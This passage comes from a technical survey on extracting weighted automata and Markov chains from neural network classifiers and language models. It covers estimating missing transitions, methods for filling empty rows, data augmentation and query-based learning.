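4. Average the scores over all positions.

With $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary Good–Turing estimate. In the sequence A A A B B C C C A A D D, no item occurs exactly once, so Good–Turing gives 0. With $\tau = 3$, every A scores 0 because another A lies outside the window, and every B, C and D scores 1 because all their copies lie within it. The estimate is 7/12 (58%), close to the 3/5 (60%) that Good–Turing would give if each run of identical letters counted as one draw. The computation is fast even for long traces, since it needs only the first and last position of each item.

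The window has to be long enough for the chain to forget where it was. The usual measure of this is the mixing time $T$, the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is close to its long-run distribution whatever the starting state. With a window of about $T \log(n/T)$, the mean squared error of WingIt is at most of the order of

$$\frac{T}{n} \log\frac{n}{T}.$$

No estimator can improve on this bound by more than the logarithmic factor for all chains with that mixing time. The bound does not depend on the number of states, which matters for extracted models because they can have far more possible transitions than observations.

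The mixing time is unknown in practice, so Pananjady and colleagues suggest choosing the window from the data. They measure how many steps in the last third of the sequence show items absent from the first third, then try windows of 1, 2, 4 and so on within the first third and keep the smallest one whose estimate roughly matches. They have no proof that this works. In simulations it came close to the best window for mildly sticky chains, but needed much longer sequences when the chain stayed in the same state 90% of the time. For a chain that did so half the time, the error fell with longer sequences when the window was 8, but not when it was 4 or with Good–Turing.

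The correction mattered much less for ordinary words. Pananjady and colleagues took passages from *A Tale of Two Cities*, which has 136,092 words after preprocessing, and treated the word frequencies in the whole novel as the true ones. The missing mass fell from about 45% for passages of 600 words to about 10% for passages of 19,200 words, and the estimates were about equally accurate with every window they tried. Writers seldom repeat a word immediately, so pairs of a state and a word should be much less sticky than the states alone, and the plain estimate more trustworthy for a word-labelled automaton than for a token-free chain.

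### Rarely seen items and the next step

A researcher may also want to know how often new inputs will need a transition row that rests on only one or two observations. *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2025) gives a way to estimate the total probability of the items seen exactly once, exactly twice, and so on. It uses the windowed method for items with low counts and simple frequencies for items with high counts, switching at about the cube root of $n$, which would be 59 occurrences for the news data. The proof covers any process whose dependence on the past fades exponentially, including some hidden Markov models. That generality helps because a sequence of abstract states is usually not a Markov chain, even when the network's full internal state determines what happens next. However, the guaranteed error of the whole set of estimates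 shrinks only as $n^{-1/6}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes about 64 times as much data.

Missing mass also differs from the probability that the next step of a trace is new. In the sticky chain above, a fresh draw is new with probability 97.5%, but the chain makes a fresh draw only a quarter of the time, so the next step is new with probability about 24%. *Next-token functional estimation* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2026) estimates this next-step probability by removing only the window that follows each position and keeping everything before it. In the twelve-letter example, only the first B, the first C and the first D now score 1, so the estimate is 3/12.

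Both methods assume one long sequence, whereas a text classifier restarts with every sentence. If the sentences are independent samples, a researcher can leave out one whole sentence at a time instead of using a window. The fraction of steps whose transition occurs in no other sentence then estimates the share of steps in a new sentence whose transitions will be missing from the extracted model. This estimate applies only to sentences from the same source. Headlines from another newspaper, or deliberately altered sentences, may require missing transitions far more often.

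### Error bounds for learned chains

Identifying the missing transitions takes far more data than estimating how much is missing. *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) calculates the sequence length needed to learn all of a chain's transition probabilities. This length depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades and on the probability of the rarest state. If the rarest state accounts for one step in a million, observing what follows it even a few times takes several million steps.

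Small errors in transition probabilities can also cause large errors in the chain's overall behaviour. Suppose state 1 leads to states 2 and 3 with probability 0.001 each, and otherwise the chain stays in state 1. States 2 and 3 are final, so the chain ends in state 2 half the time. If a researcher estimates the two probabilities as 0.0005 and 0.0015, each estimate is off by only 0.0005, but the learned chain ends in state 2 a quarter of the time. If the move to state 2 never appears in the data, the learned chain never ends there.

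The simplest guarantee on overall behaviour concerns a single question, such as whether a process that starts in state 1 reaches a failure state before it returns to state 1. A chain fitted by counting transitions gives a failure probability exactly equal to the share of observed runs that failed. By a standard sampling bound, 185 independent runs are enough to estimate the true failure probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The researcher does not need to know which transitions are possible, because runs that use an unseen transition are probably too rare to change the answer much.

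A guarantee that covers many questions at once needs stronger assumptions. It is impossible for all properties expressible in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing runs of a system, because for any finite amount of data some formula magnifies a tiny error in one transition. For computation tree logic, another such language, it is possible if the learned chain has exactly the same set of possible transitions as the true one. Suppose the errors in each row add up to at most $\eta$. Suppose also that, from every state where it is still open whether the chain will reach some target, the matter is settled within $\ell$ steps with probability at least $c$. The error in the probability of reaching the target is then less than

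$$\frac{\ell\,\eta}{c}.$$

In the three-state example, $\eta$ is 0.001, $\ell$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.002. The bound is 0.5, twice the actual error of 0.25.

To keep the set of possible transitions intact, the researcher uses Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number $\alpha$ to the count of every possible transition, including those with a count of zero. If state $i$ has $k_i$ possible successors and the data contains $n_{ij}$ moves from $i$ to $j$ out of $n_i$ moves in total, the estimate is

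$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + k_i\,\alpha}$$

for a possible transition and zero for an impossible one. An engineer who designed a machine may know which of its parts can fail without knowing how often they do. A researcher who extracts states from a neural network has no such list of possible transitions. Treating every transition as possible does not solve the problem, because it gives probability to moves that the network may never make. In the 595-state model of DeepSpeech, a state that the network left 100 times has at least 495 successors with a count of zero. With $\alpha = 1$, smoothing would give them at least 495/695, or 71%, of the probability.

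## Filling empty transitions without running new inputs

An automaton cannot score a sentence that needs a missing row until the researcher fills in that row. The simplest choices, zeros and equal probabilities, use no information about the word or the state. Other methods reuse transitions that the network made on a similar word or from a similar state. The filled-in values are guesses, because the network never read that word in that state.

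### Zeros, equal probabilities and smoothing

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, null filling left most sentences with no weight, and so no basis for a prediction. It matched the network's label on 57% of comments, little better than giving every comment the same label, since half the comments in the data are toxic.

A researcher can also leave rarely observed states out of the model. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) charts how language-model agents move from one action to the next, and includes the transitions out of a state only if the agents visited it at least 20 times. With 20 visits, an estimated probability of one half still has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Leaving states out is reasonable in a chart of typical behaviour, but an automaton that has to label every sentence needs values in every row of the transition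 table it might use.

Uniform filling, which makes every next state equally likely, preserves the total weight but erases the effect of the earlier words. If the last word of a title is rare and its row is missing for every state that still has weight, the prediction is the plain average of all the states' label probabilities, whatever the earlier words were. Uniform filling still did much better than filling with zeros, matching the network's label on 86% of comments.

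Wei and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both credit uniform filling to *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019), which tested it only on small formal languages. That paper also describes another rule for transitions that its main procedure leaves undefined. The algorithm takes the most probable known prefix that leads to the state, appends the token, and chooses the existing state that best matches the result. This rule is better informed than the other methods, which guess, because it requires querying the network about the extended prefix.

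Laplace smoothing, which adds a constant $\alpha$ to every count, makes empty rows uniform, so it differs from uniform filling only in rows that have some data. With 40 states and $\alpha = 1$, a row with a single observation assigns the observed destination a probability of only 2/41, or 4.9%, and spreads the other 95% over states the network did not move to. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the observed destination gets 72%.

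*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses $\alpha = 1$ for its agent chains, where the constant does less harm because most of the chains have only five or six states and two final outcomes, success and failure. It also gives a 95% interval for each probability, so readers can see which rows are based on little data. For one agent design, the interval for the probability of succeeding immediately after a tool call is 3.9% to 9.4%. After a "wait" step, which presumably occurred less often, it is 0.7% to 15.3%.

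Such intervals would be misleading for an automaton with many states. The calculation assumes that every possible row is equally plausible before any data is seen, and with 40 states, nearly all possible rows spread their probability over many next states. For an empty row, the 95% interval for each next state would run from 0.06% to 9.0%. Actual rows can be far more concentrated. In the row for "health" in Zhang and colleagues' news automaton, a single next state has a probability of 56%.

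*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) smooths only the transitions that make sense in the domain. The system watches an agent, such as a simulated household robot or a self-driving car, and estimates the probability that it will stay safe. Experts define the states by true-or-false conditions and rule out impossible moves, so a car that has crashed cannot go on to reach its destination. Clusters of a network's vectors come with no such list. In the driving tests, the researchers used unsmoothed frequencies because their accuracy guarantee for the smoothed model would have required far too many traces.

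### Borrowing from a similar word

Zhang and colleagues fill a missing row with the row of a similar word. When the automaton needs the missing row for a word in state $i$, the method ranks all the words that the network read in state $i$ by the distance between their vectors and the new word's vector, then copies the row of the nearest one. If the network has read "good" but not "great" in that state, "great" gets the row for "good". The method also works for a word that never occurs in the extraction data, if the word has a vector. The symbols of a formal language have no measurable similarity, so Zhang and colleagues use uniform filling for them.

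With abstract states built from the network's internal vectors, nearest-word filling reached a consistency rate of 0.77 on news titles, compared with 0.50 for uniform filling. On comments, the rates were 0.86 and 0.77. Nearest-word filling was about 30 times slower because it has to compute and sort the distances, taking 256 seconds instead of 8 on news titles and 510 instead of 17 on comments.

Words with similar meanings can affect a classifier very differently. Wei and colleagues gave their news classifier the title "exercise helps her age swimmingly", which it labelled as health with probability 98.9%. When they replaced "exercise" with "sports", a close neighbour in the general-purpose GloVe word vectors, the probability of the sport label rose to 92.7%. Copying one word's row to the other would therefore be a serious mistake. Vectors trained with the classifier might keep the two words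 further apart.

An adversarial test by Wei and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common such failures are. Replacing the most influential word in each test sentence with a GloVe neighbour caused a wrong label for 17% of news titles and 6% of comments, so a neighbour was usually a safe substitute even for the word that mattered most. But the test could use any neighbour in the vocabulary, whereas nearest-word filling can use only words that the network has processed in the same state. A state visited 30 times has at most 30 candidates, and the nearest may not be similar.

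### Borrowing from similar states

Wei and colleagues keep the word and borrow from other states. Their method, which they introduced in 2022, rests on two observations: states with similar label probabilities tend to respond similarly to a word, and many words leave the network in the state where it already was. Let $M[i,k]$ be the Euclidean distance between the centres of states $i$ and $k$, and let $C_\sigma$ be the count matrix for word $\sigma$. The filled row is

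$$E_\sigma(i,j) = \beta \cdot \frac{\sum_{k} e^{-M[i,k]}\, C_\sigma(k,j)}{\sum_{l}\sum_{k} e^{-M[i,k]}\, C_\sigma(k,l)} + (1-\beta)\cdot \delta_{ij},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The fraction adds up the word's transitions from all the other states, with more weight on nearby states, and scales the result so that it sums to 1. The parameter $\beta$, called the reference rate, is the probability of following these borrowed transitions. With probability $1-\beta$ the automaton stays where it is.

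In the three-state example from the first section, the word's counts are (1, 3, 0) from state 1 and (1, 1, 0) from state 2, and the row for state 3 is missing. Wei and colleagues suppose that state 1 is close enough to state 3 to get twice the weight of state 2. The weighted counts are then

$$2 \times (1, 3, 0) + 1 \times (1, 1, 0) = (3, 7, 0),$$

which scale to (0.3, 0.7, 0). With $\beta = 0.5$, half of this is (0.15, 0.35, 0), and the other half of the probability stays in state 3. The filled row is (0.15, 0.35, 0.5).

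Distance has limited influence on the result because two lists of label probabilities can be at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart. The nearest possible state therefore gets at most $e^{\sqrt{2}}$, or about 4.1, times the weight of the most distant one. The formula also adds up counts rather than probabilities, which favours states where the word is common. Five observations from a state that predicts the opposite label would outweigh one from a nearly identical state.

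If a word occurs only once in the extraction data, the distances have no effect, because the same weight appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels out. Every missing row for that word then gives probability $\beta$ to the one observed destination and $1-\beta$ to staying in the current state. If the word never occurs in the extraction data, the fraction is still zero divided by zero.

Distance-weighted filling with $\beta = 0.3$ raised agreement to 80% on news titles and 91% on comments. It also brought the two sets of label probabilities closer together, lowering the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.21 with uniform filling to 0.10 on news titles, and from 0.06 to 0.02 on comments. The whole extraction took 70 seconds instead of 56 on news titles, and 200 instead of 180 on comments. The method also beat zeros and uniform filling at every number of clusters Wei and colleagues tried.

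The table gives all the consistency rates as percentages.

| Study | Data | Trace | Zeros | Uniform | Nearest word | Distance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | News titles | Internal vectors | – | 50 | 77 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | News titles | Outputs | – | 56 | 75 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Comments | Internal vectors | – | 77 | 86 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Comments | Outputs | – | 77 | 83 | – |
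| Wei and colleagues | News titles | Outputs | 26 | 60 | – | 80 |
| Wei and colleagues | Comments | Outputs | 57 | 86 | – | 91 |

These results do not show that borrowing from states is more accurate than borrowing from words. The two groups trained separate classifiers on the same two collections, counted different vocabularies, and attached label probabilities to the abstract states in different ways. Even when both groups used uniform filling and output traces, their results differed by four points on news titles and nine on comments. It is fairer to compare each method's improvement over uniform filling, which is almost the same for both. With output traces, nearest-word filling gained 19 points on news titles and 6 on comments, while distance-weighted filling gained 20 and 5. Distance-weighted filling has a clear advantage only in speed.

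### How much of the gain comes from staying put

Wei and colleagues based the reference rate on the share of observed transitions that stay in the same state. A value of 0.3 would suit a network that stays in the same state on about 70% of words. They also tried rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their method beat uniform filling only at rates below about 0.7 and worked best below 0.5.

At a reference rate of 0.9, a filled row consists almost entirely of borrowed transitions, and it did no better than a row of equal probabilities. This is less surprising for words that the network has processed once or twice. At a high rate, such a word sends the automaton to the same one or two states from almost any state, so the effect of the earlier words is lost. Keeping the automaton in its current state preserves that effect, which is usually right for a word that has little to do with the topic.

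Wei and colleagues did not test a rate of zero, at which a missing row leaves the automaton in its current state. That rule needs no distances or borrowed counts, and it may account for most of the improvement from 60% to 80% on news titles. Without the test, we can't tell how much the borrowed transitions add.

Using a single reference rate for all words also creates an inconsistency. Suppose "touchdown" occurs three times in the data and moves the network to the sport state each time. From the states where the network read it, the automaton moves to the sport state with probability 1. From every other state it does so with probability 0.3, although the word is presumably just as strong a sign of sport there. Staying in the current state suits uninformative words, but it understates the effect of rare, informative ones.

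### Mixing every matrix with the identity

Wei and colleagues make a separate adjustment to all rows, including those with plenty of data. They replace each transition matrix by

$$\hat{E}_\sigma = \alpha \cdot I_n + (1-\alpha)\cdot E_\sigma,$$

where $I_n$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged. The number $\alpha$, which they call the static probability, is unrelated to the smoothing constant. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the first row of the three-state example changes from (0.25, 0.75, 0) to (0.4, 0.6, 0), and the filled third row from (0.15, 0.35, 0.5) to (0.12, 0.28, 0.6).

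The purpose is to retain more of the earlier context. Each new running vector is $\alpha$ times the old vector plus $1-\alpha$ times the result of reading the new word. The result of reading word $j$ therefore has weight $(1-\alpha)\,\alpha^{i-j}$ in the vector after word $i$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the latest word's result has a weight of 60%, the previous one's 24% and the one before that 9.6%.

Wei and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.4$ for news titles and 0.2 for comments. With distance-weighted filling, label agreement rose by two points on news titles and from 91% to 92% on comments, but the divergence worsened on both (from 0.02 to 0.03 on comments). They attribute the worse divergence to the adjustment, which makes every transition smaller. The automaton still favours the right label, but its probabilities change less than the network's do. At $\alpha = 1$ it would never leave its start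 state.

This adjustment helped automata with uniform filling more, raising their agreement from 60% to 71% on news titles and from 86% to 89% on comments. A uniform row erases information about the earlier words, and mixing in the identity restores part of it. These gains are further evidence that much of the benefit of better filling comes from keeping the automaton in its current state.

### Checking filled rows against hidden ones

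Agreement on labels is weak evidence that individual filled rows are right. Suppose again that the three states in the example give the label "positive" probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and that all the weight is on state 3 when the last word arrives. The filled row (0.15, 0.35, 0.5) gives "positive" a score of 0.595, and a uniform row gives it 0.533. If the network always moves to state 2, its score is about 0.9. All three predict "positive", so the test counts both guesses as correct, although each gives the true destination only about a third of the probability. Many sentences also use few or no missing rows, so agreement on them is little or no evidence that the rows were filled well.

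Wrong rows matter more when a researcher reads the automaton as an explanation of the network. Wei and colleagues use their matrices to calculate how much each word influences each label by averaging the change in label probabilities over all the states. For a word that occurs twice in the data, at least 38 of the 40 rows in that average are guesses. The most influential words they list are mostly sensible, such as "asthma" and "therapy" for health. That is mild evidence for the matrices, but the listed words could all be ones with well-observed rows.

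A more direct check is to delete the counts from rows with many observations, fill those rows by each method and compare the results with the original rows. The comparison can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or the probability that each filled row gives to the deleted transitions. The methods tested should include the rule of always staying in the current state.

Dagan, Lee and Pereira ran a test of this kind on text in the late 1990s, in *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*. They estimated the probability that one word follows another when the pair never occurs in the training text, by averaging over words similar to the first. The standard method at the time used the overall frequency of the second word instead. On held-out text from the *Wall Street Journal*, averaging over similar words gave 20% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text,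 on unseen pairs than the standard method did. The improvement over the whole test text was only 2.4%, because unseen pairs made up 10.6% of it.

Dagan and colleagues' method has two features that could improve distance-weighted filling. It averages probabilities instead of counts, so a word does not dominate merely because it is common. It also has a parameter that adjusts how quickly a neighbour's influence falls with distance, which could be set using hidden rows. Wei and colleagues fix that rate. Dagan and colleagues also found that their estimates became noticeably worse when they discarded pairs that occur only once, which suggests that rows with very few observations are still useful for filling others.

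Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues report a hidden-row check, and nobody appears to have published one for automata extracted from neural networks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests its chains on held-out data, but it compares overall success curves on simulated traces, not individual rows.

The published figures for Zhang and colleagues' news automaton allow a rough check of one row. The word "health" moves all the weight out of a state that leans towards US news and business. If that row were missing, distance-weighted filling with a reference rate of 0.3 would keep at least 70% of the weight in that state, whatever the other rows contained. This estimate would be badly wrong, but "health" is an unusually informative word for a classifier with a health label. Filling would probably be much more accurate for words such as "for".

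A full check would also have to account for how hidden rows differ from missing ones. Rows with many observations mostly belong to common words, which have many transitions in other states to borrow from. The typical missing row belongs to a word the network has processed only once or twice. To imitate this, the researcher would have to hide the row and also delete all but one or two of the word's other observations.

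## Adding altered sentences to reveal more transitions

Running more sentences through the network replaces guesses with observations. A researcher who has no more natural text can alter the sentences already in the extraction data so that the network processes new words in familiar contexts. Wei and colleagues use synonym replacement, which swaps a word for a similar one, and dropout, which swaps a word for a token that stands for any unknown word.

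A replacement that changes a sentence's correct label produces a mislabelled example in training, but it does no harm in extraction, because the researcher counts only what the network does. For example, if "sports" replaces "exercise" and the network moves to a sport state instead of a health state, that transition is a correct observation for the "sports" row.

### Altering a sentence word by word

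The 2023 version of the method has five steps:

1. For each word in the vocabulary, list the five words whose vectors are closest to its own.
2. Go through a training sentence word by word. With probability 0.4, replace the word with one of its five neighbours, chosen at random.
3. If step 2 leaves the word unchanged, turn it into the unknown-word token with probability 0.2.
4. Add the altered sentence to the extraction data, and repeat for every training sentence.
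5. Run the extraction data through the fixed network and extract the automaton as before.

Each word therefore has a 40% chance of becoming a neighbour, a 12% chance (0.6 × 0.2) of becoming the unknown-word token, and a 48% chance of staying the same. A ten-word sentence keeps 4.8 of its words on average, and about one such sentence in 1,500 would stay unchanged.

Wei and colleagues give the example "I really like this movie", in which "really" becomes the unknown-word token and "like" becomes "appreciate". The altered sentence gives the researcher an observation for one of the rows for "appreciate", a word that may be rare in the data. That row is for the state the network reaches after "I" and an unknown word, which may differ from the state it reaches after "I really". The network may also read the unchanged words "this" and "movie" in different states than before, so an altered sentence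 can fill rows for common words too.

Most observations in the altered text follow a prefix with at least one changed word. For example, the first four words of a title all stay the same only about 5% of the time. Some of the changed prefixes will be unlike anything in the network's training data, so its response to them may not reflect its usual behaviour.

### Which words each version replaces

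The 2022 version replaced the $i$-th most frequent word with probability $1/(i+1)$. This rule changes the most common word half the time, the tenth most common one time in 11, and the median word of the news vocabulary about once in 10,000. By Zipf's law, the $i$-th word makes up about $1/(i \ln m)$ of the text, where $m$ is the size of the vocabulary. The expected share of words replaced is then

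$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{i \ln m} \cdot \frac{1}{i+1} = \frac{1}{\ln m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m+1}\right) \approx \frac{1}{\ln m}.$$

For the news titles this is about 10%, or one word in a ten-word title, compared with four under the 2023 rule. Ten out of every 11 replacements affect the ten most common words. Each of these words has five neighbours, so at most 50 different replacements are possible for them. The neighbours are probably common too, since the most frequent English words are ones like "to" and "of". The 2022 rule therefore adds few observations of rare words. It also almost never replaces a rare word, so most of a rare word's existing transitions are counted a second time.

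The 2023 rule can add many more occurrences of a rare word than the 2022 rule, but only if the word is a neighbour of words that are common enough. For example, if a word occurs twice in the news data, an altered copy keeps an average of 0.96 of the two original occurrences, so it loses 1.04. Each time a word that has the rare word as a neighbour occurs, the rule puts the rare word in its place with probability 0.4 × 1/5, or 0.08. If the rare word is a neighbour of the 40th most common word, which occurs about 520 times, the copy gains about 42 occurrences, compared with between two and three under the 2022 rule. If it is a neighbour only of five words as rare as itself, the copy gains an average of 0.8 occurrences, which is fewer than it loses.

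The 42 new occurrences would appear where titles contain the common word, so they would mostly be in the states in which the network usually reads that word. This is useful because new titles are more likely to require those states' rows than the others.

Dropout helps with words that never occur in the extraction data, for which distance-weighted filling has no transitions to use. Under the 2023 rule, an altered copy of the news titles contains about 24,700 unknown-word tokens, an average of 618 for each of the 40 states. The token's matrix is therefore one of the best observed in the automaton, and it can be used for any new word. However, a footballer's surname and the name of a disease then get the same row. Dropout also adds nothing to the rows of rare words that do occur. Wei and colleagues introduce the token as a new word for the extraction and do not say whether the network learned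 a vector for it in training. If not, the network's response to the token may be arbitrary.

They also do not say whether the augmented data includes the original sentences. Their algorithm starts with an empty set and adds only altered sentences, but their complexity analysis counts the originals as well. This matters for rare words because, without the originals, a word that occurs once would be missing from its original position 52% of the time, and the automaton might lose its only natural observation of that word. They do not state how many altered copies of each sentence they used, or which word vectors determined the neighbours.

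### Gains of two to five points

Wei and colleagues tested the altered sentences on automata that already used identity mixing, which keeps part of the weight in the current state. The table compares extraction from the original data with extraction from the augmented data.

| Data | Filling | Label agreement | Divergence | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | Uniform | 71% → 76% | 0.22 → 0.18 | 64 → 81 s |
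| News titles | Distance-weighted | 82% → 84% | 0.13 → 0.12 | 78 → 85 s |
| Comments | Uniform | 89% → 91% | 0.06 → 0.05 | 191 → 295 s |
| Comments | Distance-weighted | 92% → 94% | 0.03 → 0.02 | 211 → 315 s |

Agreement and divergence both improved in all four cases, unlike with identity mixing. With distance-weighted filling, adding the altered sentences reduced the automaton's disagreements with the network by about a ninth on news titles and a quarter on comments.

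On news titles, adding sentences helped more with uniform filling than with distance-weighted filling. This is expected if the new sentences replace filled rows with observed ones, since uniform rows are worse guesses and replacing them helps more. But distance-weighted filling reached 82% without any new sentences, while uniform filling reached only 76% with them. For a researcher who can either add sentences or improve the filling method, but not both, better filling is the better choice, and it is also faster.

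The complete method raised agreement on news titles by 24 points, from 60% with uniform filling alone to 84%, although Wei and colleagues give the gain as 22 points. Only two of the 24 points come from the altered sentences. Wei and colleagues give the complete method's run time as 81 seconds, but their results show 85; 81 seconds is the time for uniform filling with augmented data.

The run times are only approximate. Altering the sentences and running them through the network should take equally long whichever filling method follows. The extra time on comments was 104 seconds with both methods, but on news titles it was 17 seconds with uniform filling and 7 with distance-weighted filling, probably because of ordinary variation between runs.

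### Unanswered questions about the gains

Wei and colleagues do not report how many empty rows the altered sentences filled. For the news data, the share of rows with at least one observation would rise from roughly 10% to about 17% if every title appears once in its original form and once altered, all states are equally likely before every word, and the replacements leave the relative frequencies of words about the same. Even if the replacements were spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, the share would reach only about 22%. Ten altered copies of each title, with relative frequencies unchanged, would still leave about half the rows empty, so altered sentences reduce the need for filling but do not remove it.

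The experiments always used synonym replacement and dropout together, so the contribution of each is unknown. Dropout may explain much of the gain if many test titles contain a word that the extraction data lacks, because it gives the automaton an observed matrix to use instead of a guess. Running the extraction with each tactic alone would show how much each contributes.

Wei and colleagues also report only one result for each setting. The news test set has 8,000 titles, so a gain of two points is about 160 titles, which is more than the choice of test titles would be likely to produce by chance. But the published rates are rounded, so the true gain could be anywhere from one to three points. The random replacements and the random starting points of k-means also vary from run to run, and the paper gives no measure of that variation.

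A fairer test would compare altered sentences with the same number of natural ones. A researcher could extract one automaton from half of the training titles, a second from that half plus an altered copy of it, and a third from all the titles. If the second automaton agreed with the network almost as often as the third, altered titles would be nearly as good as real ones. If the second barely improved on the first, the network's responses to altered titles would help little in predicting its responses to real ones.

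The researcher also cannot tell from agreement on labels whether the new rows match those that natural text would have produced. This can be checked without running the network again, because many rows for common words have plenty of observations in both the original and the altered sentences. Counting transitions separately in the two sets, with the same abstract states, gives two versions of each row, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much they differ. If the two versions are similar, the researcher has more reason to trust the altered sentences for rows that natural text never fills, although those rows mostly belong to rarer words.

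### Paraphrases and filled-in blanks

Language models can now write more fluent variants than a list of neighbours allows. Most of the recent evidence on such variants comes from methods that explain a single prediction. The best known, LIME, fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs on many altered versions of one sentence, and the linear model's weights show how much each word mattered. According to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), LIME produces these versions by masking or replacing some of the words. A related method, described in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024), replaces words with padding tokens, much as dropout replaces them with the unknown-word token.

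*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of altering sentences. Standard LIME deletes random words. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) has a language model paraphrase the sentence freely. In the LIME-LLM method, the researcher fixes which words must stay, and a language model fills in the blanks. Of the 20 versions of each sentence, half are meant to keep the classifier's label and half to change it.

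Mihaila and colleagues scored each method on 50 sentences from each of three data sets, by how well it ranked the words that human annotators had marked as important. A perfect score is 1, and random ranking scores 0.5.

| Task | Deleted words | Free paraphrase | Filled-in blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.510 | 0.439 | 0.681 |
| Hateful and offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.480 | 0.627 |
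| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.391 | 0.598 |

Filling in blanks did best on all three tasks, and free paraphrase scored below chance on each. Mihaila and colleagues explain that paraphrase did poorly because it can change wording, syntax and tone at once, and a linear model cannot separate their effects on the prediction. This problem is much smaller for a weighted automaton, because the researcher records the state before and after every word. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against using paraphrases for extraction. The annotators' markings also show which words matter to people, and a classifier may rely on others.

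Paraphrasing sometimes failed altogether, which is more relevant to extraction. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hateful and offensive posts, 4% of the ungrammatical sentences and none of the film reviews. Mihaila and colleagues think that safety filters probably blocked the paraphrases. A researcher who used a language model to augment the toxic comments in Wei and colleagues' data could have the same problem. The new sentences would then be mostly harmless, and would add few observations of the states that the network enters on toxic text.

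Language models also tend to choose words that are too similar to the originals. Mihaila and colleagues wanted replacements that changed a sentence's label, but a model might replace "terrible" with "poor" instead of "great", so they forbade synonyms for the important words. Synonym replacement has the same limitation in extraction, because a close synonym will often leave the network in the state it would have reached anyway. It can add a row for the new word but seldom leads to unfamiliar states.

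*Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* warns that using a text generator means explaining one black box with another that may be more complicated. This risk is smaller when extracting a finite-state model, because the generator only supplies inputs and the network being studied determines every transition.

No one appears to have tested paraphrases, filled-in blanks, or back-translation as data for weighted automata. Back-translation rephrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back.

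### Text that a language model writes itself

Unlike a classifier, a language model can generate the sentences used to extract a finite-state model from it. Researchers already use such data to fit hidden Markov models that approximate a language model. A hidden Markov model has one matrix for the probabilities of moving between hidden states and another for the probability of each token in each state. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) gives the number of parameters for $h$ states and $V$ tokens as $h^2 + hV + h$, where the last term covers the starting probabilities.

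*Norm-Q* (2025) fits a hidden Markov model with 4,096 states to 200,000 sentences sampled from GPT2-large, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The hidden Markov model's two matrices have 8,192 rows in total, while a weighted automaton with the same states would have about 206 million, one for each pair of state and token. The sentences contain at most 32 tokens each, or 6.4 million altogether. That would give the hidden Markov model an average of about 1,560 steps per state, but could fill at most about 3% of the automaton's rows. Like a token-free chain, the hidden Markov model avoids most of the sparsity because its moves between states do not depend on the token.

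Sampling without a prompt produces transitions about as often as they occur in the model's unprompted writing, so rare transitions remain rare. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) attributes this method to the earlier systems GeLaTo and Ctrl-G. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, sampled ten million sequences and matched them to the task. They used no prompts for a general approximation of GPT-2 Large. They had GPT-2 Large continue prompts from a collection designed to test for toxicity when the extracted model was meant to steer it away from toxic text. They did not compare prompted and unprompted samples on the same task, so the benefit of the prompts is unclear.

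A standard hidden Markov model remained insensitive to context even after training on ten million sequences. Yidou-Weng and colleagues gave it the beginning "they fired the coach after just one", then changed "coach" to "employee". Its predictions for the next word hardly changed, although "season" and "game" should be much more likely after "coach". Part of the reason is the model's limited number of states. They prove that the information such a model can pass from earlier words to later ones is at most the logarithm of that number, which is 12 bits for 4,096 states. More text can improve the estimated probabilities, but it cannot raise this limit.

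Query-based methods choose some of their inputs by looking for errors in the current automaton, whereas random alterations and free sampling don't take account of which transitions are still missing. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*, by Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, searches for counterexamples (inputs on which the automaton and the network disagree) and uses them to refine the automaton step by step.

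## Generating inputs aimed at chosen transitions

A researcher who knows which transition row is missing can build an input to observe it. The most direct input is a prefix (the beginning of a sentence) that takes the network to the state where the transition starts, followed by the token that the network has never read in that state. If no known prefix reaches the state, the researcher can alter existing inputs thousands of times and keep those that trigger states or transitions not seen before.

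### Extending a prefix by every token

$L^*$, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, is the systematic version of the first method. It learns an automaton from answers to queries. In 2018, Weiss and colleagues applied it to recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query compares the current automaton with the network and, if they differ, returns a counterexample.

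The algorithm keeps the network's answers in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each cell records whether the network accepts the prefix followed by the suffix. Prefixes with identical rows count as the same state, and each state has an access prefix, a string that leads to it. The algorithm appends every token in the alphabet to every access prefix. If an extended prefix's row matches no existing state, that prefix becomes the access prefix of a new state, and the algorithm extends it in turn. Once all extensions lead to existing states, the automaton has a transition for every state and token.

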